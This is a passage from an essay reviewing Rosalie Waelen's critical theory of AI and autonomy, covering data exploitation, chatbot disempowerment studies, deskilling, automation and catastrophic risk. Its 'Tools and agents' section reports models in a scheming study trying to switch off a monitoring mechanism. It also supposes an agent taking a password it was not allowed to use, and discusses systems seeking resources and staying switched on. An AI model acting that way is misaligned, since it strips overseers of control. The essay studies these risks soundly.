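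Waelen rejects this because people who message friends or search for a recipe are living their lives, and the data are a by-product. The platforms sell advertisers predictions, which they make themselves by combining and analysing data, so users don't actively make the product as factory workers do. She rejects for the same reason a similar argument by Nikhil Venkatesh, who compared users to Marx's producers on the grounds that online activity, like work, expresses a person's inner life.

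She does keep two of Venkatesh's ideas. One is that data about people are a manifestation of the self. She infers from this that people have a moral right of self-ownership over their data, but denies that this has to entitle them to a share of the profits. Such a material right would commit her to libertarian premises about property that most Marxists reject.

The other idea is that people need these platforms for their social lives. Waelen uses Hallie Liberto's argument that a person can suffer wrongful exploitation even when she has reasonable alternatives, if all of them come with unjust burdens, which Liberto calls a double bind. Users could refuse cookies, pay in cash and ask their friends to switch to a more private messaging app, but they would find it harder to take part in social life and perhaps to do their jobs. They have to give up either control of their data or meeting their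 social needs, and the companies use their power to keep them in that position. Shops without checkouts, where cameras record what customers take, serve no obvious social need, so for these Waelen widens what people would give up from social needs to participation in modern life.

The argument explains why clicking "I agree" proves so little, but its parts do not fit together well. Waelen says that collecting data is appropriation rather than a transaction, since companies take the data, often without people's knowledge. Yet by her own account most theorists of exploitation apply the term to exchanges, and a double bind requires a choice between two bad options. A woman whose face a shop records in secret has no choice to make, so what happens to her seems better called spying or theft.

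The argument for ownership also has a gap. Marx thought that workers own their products because they put themselves into making them. Waelen denies that users make anything, so she needs another reason why a by-product should belong to them. Her definition of autonomy suggests an argument for control that doesn't depend on ownership. What companies infer about people affects how others treat them and what they can do with their lives, so people have a claim to some control over those inferences.

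### What makes a judgement one's own?

According to Waelen, constitutive power is a problem to the extent that it keeps people from forming and following their own judgement. But she accepts that people form their judgement in relation to others. Parents, teachers and newspapers shaped the translator's opinions long before he had an assistant. If influence were enough to make a judgement someone else's, nobody would have any of their own. Waelen also cannot say that a judgement is one's own when it matches one's true self, because she follows Benhabib and does without a core self.

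Habermas and Forst suggest a better answer, that a judgement is a person's own if she can find out what shaped it, ask for reasons, hear other views and change her mind. Waelen comes close to this when she writes that emancipatory progress requires people to be able to contest systemic power. By this standard, a teacher who welcomes objections respects her students' autonomy, while a company that hides why it recommends a video does not respect its viewers' autonomy, even if both change someone's mind. Researchers can also test for this kind of autonomy. *When History Overrides Intent*, for example, examines whether users can revise an earlier direction they gave an assistant and keep authority over what it does.

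The standard doesn't settle every case. A woman who grew up believing that wives should obey their husbands may have every opportunity to object and see no reason to. A critic who says this judgement is not really hers needs a further argument. The critic also risks defining her identity for her, which Waelen criticises facial recognition for doing.

### Measuring the loss

Waelen admits that the framework offers little guidance on how severe an effect is, and that she did not test it on empirical cases. She argues that losses that seem minor individually become significant when a technology is part of everyday life and causes them continuously. This is plausible, but it depends on how frequent and how large the losses are. Some research from 2026 gives figures for chatbots.

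The largest of these studies, *Who's in Charge?*, comes partly from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentic or their actions do not fit their values. Since people's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion or a user let it make moral judgements for them. Claude models rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human ones, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

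The most common severe problem was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

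Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may partly reflect a change in who gives ratings. If people like the conversations that put their judgement at risk, a company that trains its chatbot to please them could make the problem worse.

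The study does not quite measure autonomy in Waelen's sense, because it measures outcomes and she also cares about capacities. Suppose the translator forgets how to write a difficult letter but agrees with every letter his assistant sends. Under the study's definition, he is not disempowered, but Waelen could say that he has lost part of his ability to judge for himself. The study also examines each conversation separately, so it cannot show what happens to a person over months or to a society.

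An experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, bears more closely on self-legislation. They studied "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines as uncritically accepting AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning. Participants solved puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that, without their knowledge, gave either the right answer or a confident wrong one. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone got about 46% right. The figure was 71% with a chatbot that gave correct answers and about 31% with one that gave wrong answers.

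Following good advice does not reduce a person's autonomy, so how often people followed bad advice is more telling. In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed it over 90% of the time when it was right and about 80% of the time when it was wrong. The gap should have been much wider if they had checked its answers against their own reasoning. However, some may have opened the chat because they were already stuck, and short puzzles cannot show whether relying on a chatbot harms people's judgement in the long run.

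Studies that ask people how much control they feel they have give mixed results. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that users' satisfaction with chatbots exceeded their sense of control over them by 0.72 standard deviations, but *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), which Google funded, links how people use AI to the agency they feel they gain from it. Such feelings matter to self-development, since people who feel capable may attempt more. They are less reliable as evidence of self-legislation, because in Shaw and Nave's experiments, access to the chatbot made participants more confident in their answers even when it had misled them.

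## 2024 to 2026: Automation, progress and the dispute over AI risk

Waelen uses her framework to assess how an AI application affects people's autonomy, so she starts from an application that exists or is on its way. Since finishing her dissertation, she has written more about whether society wants such products, whose labour they replace and whose labour goes into making them.

*How Much of Our Humanity Are We Willing to Outsource to AI?* (Cammers-Goodwin and Waelen, 2024), an article in the American magazine *The Nation*, responds to Sora, an OpenAI system that makes videos from written prompts. Waelen wrote it with Sage Cammers-Goodwin, a philosopher of technology at Twente. They welcome the attention that AI ethics gets, but object that debates about regulating and improving AI treat its arrival as inevitable. As a result, they argue, hardly anyone asks whether a system like Sora is progress,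 or whether society should have it at all.

This is a demand for collective self-legislation, as the dissertation calls it, before a technology has spread. Regulators sometimes meet this demand, as the EU did with the bans in its AI Act. But no public made such a decision about generative AI. The EU settled its rules for general-purpose models only after millions of people had started using ChatGPT.

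Such a decision would also be difficult because the gains and losses fall on different people. The director Tyler Perry halted an $800 million expansion of his studio after seeing what Sora could do, since he would no longer need to build sets or travel to locations. Set builders lose work as a result, but a film student with no budget can now create scenes that were previously out of reach. Cammers-Goodwin and Waelen expect most of the profits to go to the richest one per cent. If they are right, that is a reason to tax or share the profits, but not by itself a reason to do without the technology.

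Their deeper worry is about imagination. They define imagining as coming up with a vision, and creating as turning that vision into a painting or a film. They think Sora does both. A prompt for a crowded market in Lagos in 2056, for example, specifies almost nothing about how the place looks, so Sora fills in the details. They answer the possible objection that Sora only draws on its training data by pointing out that human imagination does too. They conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities or better, threatens "the very concept of humanity", because the abilities that set people apart will no longer be unique to people.

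That conclusion assumes that human abilities matter because nobody else has them. Few people would think less of human imagination if dolphins had it too. A novelist's autonomy depends on whether she can form and pursue her own ideas, and she can still do that when a machine writes novels, although the machine could make it impossible for her to earn a living from writing. Waelen's account of power describes that problem better than an appeal to human uniqueness does.

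### Does AI take skills away?

Cammers-Goodwin and Waelen also warn that AI will deskill people, just as calculators reduced the need for mental arithmetic and satellite navigation reduced the need to read maps. They write that there must be a limit to the qualities people are willing to outsource. They do not say where it lies, but Waelen's idea of autonomy suggests that the skills people need to form a judgement or direct their lives matter more than long division. Her dissertation gives the example of someone who relies on an emotion recognition aid around other people and loses the social skills to manage without it.

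The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In examinations done without AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% before the centres began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. The comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients, and Sánchez treats the result as a hypothesis for further research.

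A larger study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in that last phase. Almost none of the gain over their starting rate remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, so the less experienced doctors seem to have learned nothing lasting from the software.

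This does not rule out deskilling. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, the software helped mainly by finding small adenomas, many of them below that size. The Norwegian figures would therefore not reveal whether a doctor had stopped noticing the smallest growths.

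If doctors do lose skill, the loss harms patients first. It affects a doctor's autonomy when she can no longer tell whether the software is wrong, because then she can only follow its output or ignore it.

People can also keep a skill that nobody needs any more. In another trial in Sánchez's review, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, and much stronger models have come out since. None of these doctors had lost any ability, but a hospital manager might use the result to justify employing fewer of them. The *Nation* article treats deskilling and replacement as one problem, although they call for different responses. Regular practice without AI may preserve a skill, but it doesn't help someone whose employer no longer wants to pay for it.

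### Labour, work and action

In *The Desirability of Automizing Labor* (2025), Waelen surveys the dispute over whether people should welcome the automation of their jobs. She notes in the abstract, reproduced on PhilPeople, that this dispute returns with every major technological development. Appeals to autonomy can support either side. A warehouse worker who follows a scanner's instructions all day makes few decisions of her own, and she would have more room to make them if a robot did the job and she kept an income. But people also develop their abilities at work and, in Honneth's terms, earn esteem for what they contribute.

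In *Rethinking Automation and the Future of Work with Hannah Arendt* (2025), Waelen argues that this dispute needs better concepts. Arendt distinguished between labour, work and action in *The Human Condition* (1958). Labour, such as cooking and cleaning, meets the needs of life and has to be repeated once its results are used up. Work produces lasting things, such as tables, buildings and poems, which make up a shared world. Action is what people do and say among others when they start something new, above all in politics.

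Many paid jobs are labour in this sense. Waelen also draws on the more recent idea of "immaterial labour", which covers jobs that produce information, services or feelings instead of goods. She argues that modern society still revolves around labour and consumption. Arendt feared that automation would leave such a society with labourers who have no labour and know of nothing better to do with their freedom. Following this warning, Waelen adds over-consumption to the usual concerns about automation, such as unemployment and the loss of meaning. She proposes valuing work and action more highly.

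The argument adds to Waelen's idea of emancipation, because it concerns what people would do with their freedom as well as what they need to be free from. Action, in Arendt's sense, is close to collective self-legislation, since citizens who act together decide how they will live. It also bears on self-development, but here Arendt's account fits Waelen's less well. Waelen adopts Benhabib's view of life stories, which Benhabib developed partly from Arendt. But Arendt thought that nobody is the author of their own life story, because its course depends on how other people respond. Waelen's idea of owning one's life story implies more control than Arendt believed anyone could have.

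The remedy is also hard to put into practice. A cleaner with two jobs has no time for council meetings, and if machines replace her in both, she will have time but lose her wages. Arendt wanted to keep questions of material need largely out of politics. A critical theorist who wants the cleaner to take part in public life therefore has to look beyond Arendt for an account of where her income would come from.

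### The labour behind AI

In *Making AI work* (2026), Waelen and Jean-Philippe Deranty, a philosopher at Macquarie University in Sydney, trace the human labour on which AI systems depend, from mining minerals and building data centres to labelling data and checking what models produce. They borrow an image from Horkheimer, who in 1930 compared capitalist society to a skyscraper. Its owners live at the top with a view of the stars, the poor and the unemployed live near the bottom, and the whole building stands on the misery of exploited people in other parts of the world. Waelen and Deranty place AI's best-known workers, such as researchers and engineers, on the upper floors.

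They divide the wrongs further down into precarious conditions, invisibility and unequal power. Someone who labels images at home may not know which company or product she is working for. That makes it hard for her to take pride in the result or to join colleagues in demanding better pay. Customers do not see her either, because companies present work that people partly do by hand as automatic.

Waelen and Deranty interpret these wrongs as misrecognition. They grant that exploitation might seem a more obvious concept, but they prefer recognition because it also covers social, cultural and geopolitical inequality. However, recognition only partly explains low wages. Low wages may express a lack of esteem for people who label data, but a company also pays them because it profits from doing so, and it could praise its workers without raising their pay. The paper's strength is its scope, because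 an AI system could respect the autonomy of everyone who uses it and still depend on people who have very little. Waelen's dissertation mentioned these workers only briefly, among the systemic problems of computer vision.

Waelen warned in her 2022 paper that technological progress does not guarantee social progress, and she quoted Forst's demand that people keep asking whether a change serves those who are part of it. The University of Bonn lists a chapter on AI and the concept of progress that she wrote with Larissa Bolte. In the abstract for a talk she gave in April 2025, announced in *WIP presentation Rosalie Waelen 22 April* (Deranty, 2025), she wrote that early critical theorists had already questioned what progress means when technology changes. Walter Benjamin worried about what the camera did to art, and Herbert Marcuse thought that industrial capitalism made people "one-dimensional".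 Later members of the school mostly dropped the subject of technology, and Waelen wants to revive it.

Forst demands that the people affected by a change be able to question it, even if its results are good. Suppose schools adopt an AI tutor without consulting anyone and exam marks rise. Pupils are better off in one respect, but neither they nor their teachers had a chance to question the change, so it is doubtful whether this is emancipatory progress. The demand is very hard to meet for AI as a whole, because many of the people affected, such as data labellers in Nairobi, cannot vote in California, where many AI companies are based.

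### Three remarks on catastrophe

Waelen touches on catastrophic risk in three texts, and her tone differs in each. In 2022 she counted existential risk among the worries about AI's power and wrote that people might need protection from power exercised "possibly even by AI itself".

In the more restrained conclusion of her dissertation, Waelen names the play *R.U.R.*, the film *The Terminator* and the series *Westworld*, in which machines threaten to wipe out humanity. She finds a similar fear in scholarship on superintelligence, especially Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). She says people in AI ethics usually worry instead about the "many small ways" in which AI can have power over humans. Her examples are deskilling, discrimination, opaque decisions that undermine democracy and governments that use AI to control their citizens.

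In 2024, Cammers-Goodwin and Waelen wrote that concerns about superintelligence had "slowly dampened". This was doubtful even then, since less than a year earlier hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yet Cammers-Goodwin and Waelen also warned that humanity may be releasing "our ultimate replacement". They feared that people would become unskilled, uninspired and dependent, not that they would die. Still, they expected AI to equal or surpass human abilities, and anyone who expects that has a reason to ask what such systems will do and will find it harder to dismiss the question as speculation.

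### Tools and agents

Waelen's contrast with Bostrom is about the kind of harm people fear. They disagree more deeply about where AI's power comes from and what to do about it, but she does not compare their views on those questions.

Waelen treats AI as a tool of human power, whereas Bostrom argues that a highly capable system could itself become dangerous. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and stays switched on, so it may seek both without being told to. Safety researchers now look for early forms of this behaviour in real models. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, told models to pursue a goal at all costs. Some then tried, without being asked, to switch off a monitoring mechanism that stood in their way.

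Waelen's framework could describe the effects of such behaviour, since people who cannot stop a system have lost dispositional power. It is less suited to finding the cause, because its question about episodic power is how *someone* can use an application to coerce or manipulate others. If an AI agent takes a password it was not supposed to use, nobody may have been using the agent for that purpose. The missing question is what the system might do that none of its makers or users intended, and adding it does not require believing that the agent has a mind or wants anything.

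If AI's power is really the power of companies, the remedy is political, and Waelen mentions democratising the AI industry. Mühlhoff takes this position further in his 2025 manifesto. He argues that an ambitious ethics of AI should focus on aligning AI companies, rather than their systems, with human values, which means regulating the industry. He thinks it is false to describe AI systems as autonomous agents, and also harmful, because doing so feeds the hype from which the companies profit.

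A belief can be convenient for companies and still be true. Even a laboratory owned by its workers and accountable to parliament would need technical methods to test whether its model deceives people. Mühlhoff has the stronger case on who should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. When a company decides this alone, the people affected by the release have no say. Public regulation and technical research can support each other, because a law that requires safe systems achieves little if nobody can test for safety.

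### Should catastrophe come first?

People who take the risk-focused approach often argue from scale and permanence. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone would amount to 80 million expected deaths, without counting the generations who would never be born. A government can repeal an unjust law, and a company can withdraw a biased hiring system, but nobody can reverse human extinction, so researchers have to solve the problem before a dangerous system exists. Someone who cares about autonomy has reason to take this seriously, since extinction would end self-legislation and self-development for everybody.

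The 1% figure is the obvious weak point because nobody knows how to measure it. Even if it were right, it would not determine where another researcher or law would do the most good, because that depends on how much each could change. Critical theorists can add that some measures against catastrophe create new dangers. For example, a rule that let only a few companies and governments build advanced AI might make domination more likely even if it reduced the chance of an accident. Waelen makes none of these replies. She describes superintelligence as something people like to speculate about, but a speculative possibility can still deserve precautions if the loss would be large enough.

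The two approaches come closest to each other in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that happens in small steps. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. The changes reinforce one another, for instance when companies that rely on AI grow rich and use their money to influence laws. Humanity could permanently lose its influence over its future without any AI system planning to take over.

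Waelen does not discuss this scenario, but her concepts suit it well. The scenario mostly involves systemic power and results in a loss of dispositional power. It also fits her argument that small losses of autonomy become serious when they happen continuously. The remedies proposed by Kulveit and colleagues overlap with hers too. They want to strengthen democratic control, limit AI's influence over institutions, and measure how much influence people still have.

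Critical theorists usually look for a group that benefits from domination, like the owners at the top of Horkheimer's skyscraper. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, even the owners may eventually lose control, because a company that leaves decisions to people will struggle against competitors that leave them to faster machines. Taking power from the owners would then not be enough, since whoever replaced them would face the same competition.

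The scenario also raises a problem for Waelen's hopes about automation. Workers won many of their rights by threatening to stop work, a threat that depends on employers needing them. If machines did all the labour, people would have more time for what Arendt calls work and action, but they would lose a means earlier generations used to emancipate themselves. A government that needed neither their labour nor their taxes would also have less reason to listen to them, however much they took part in public debate.
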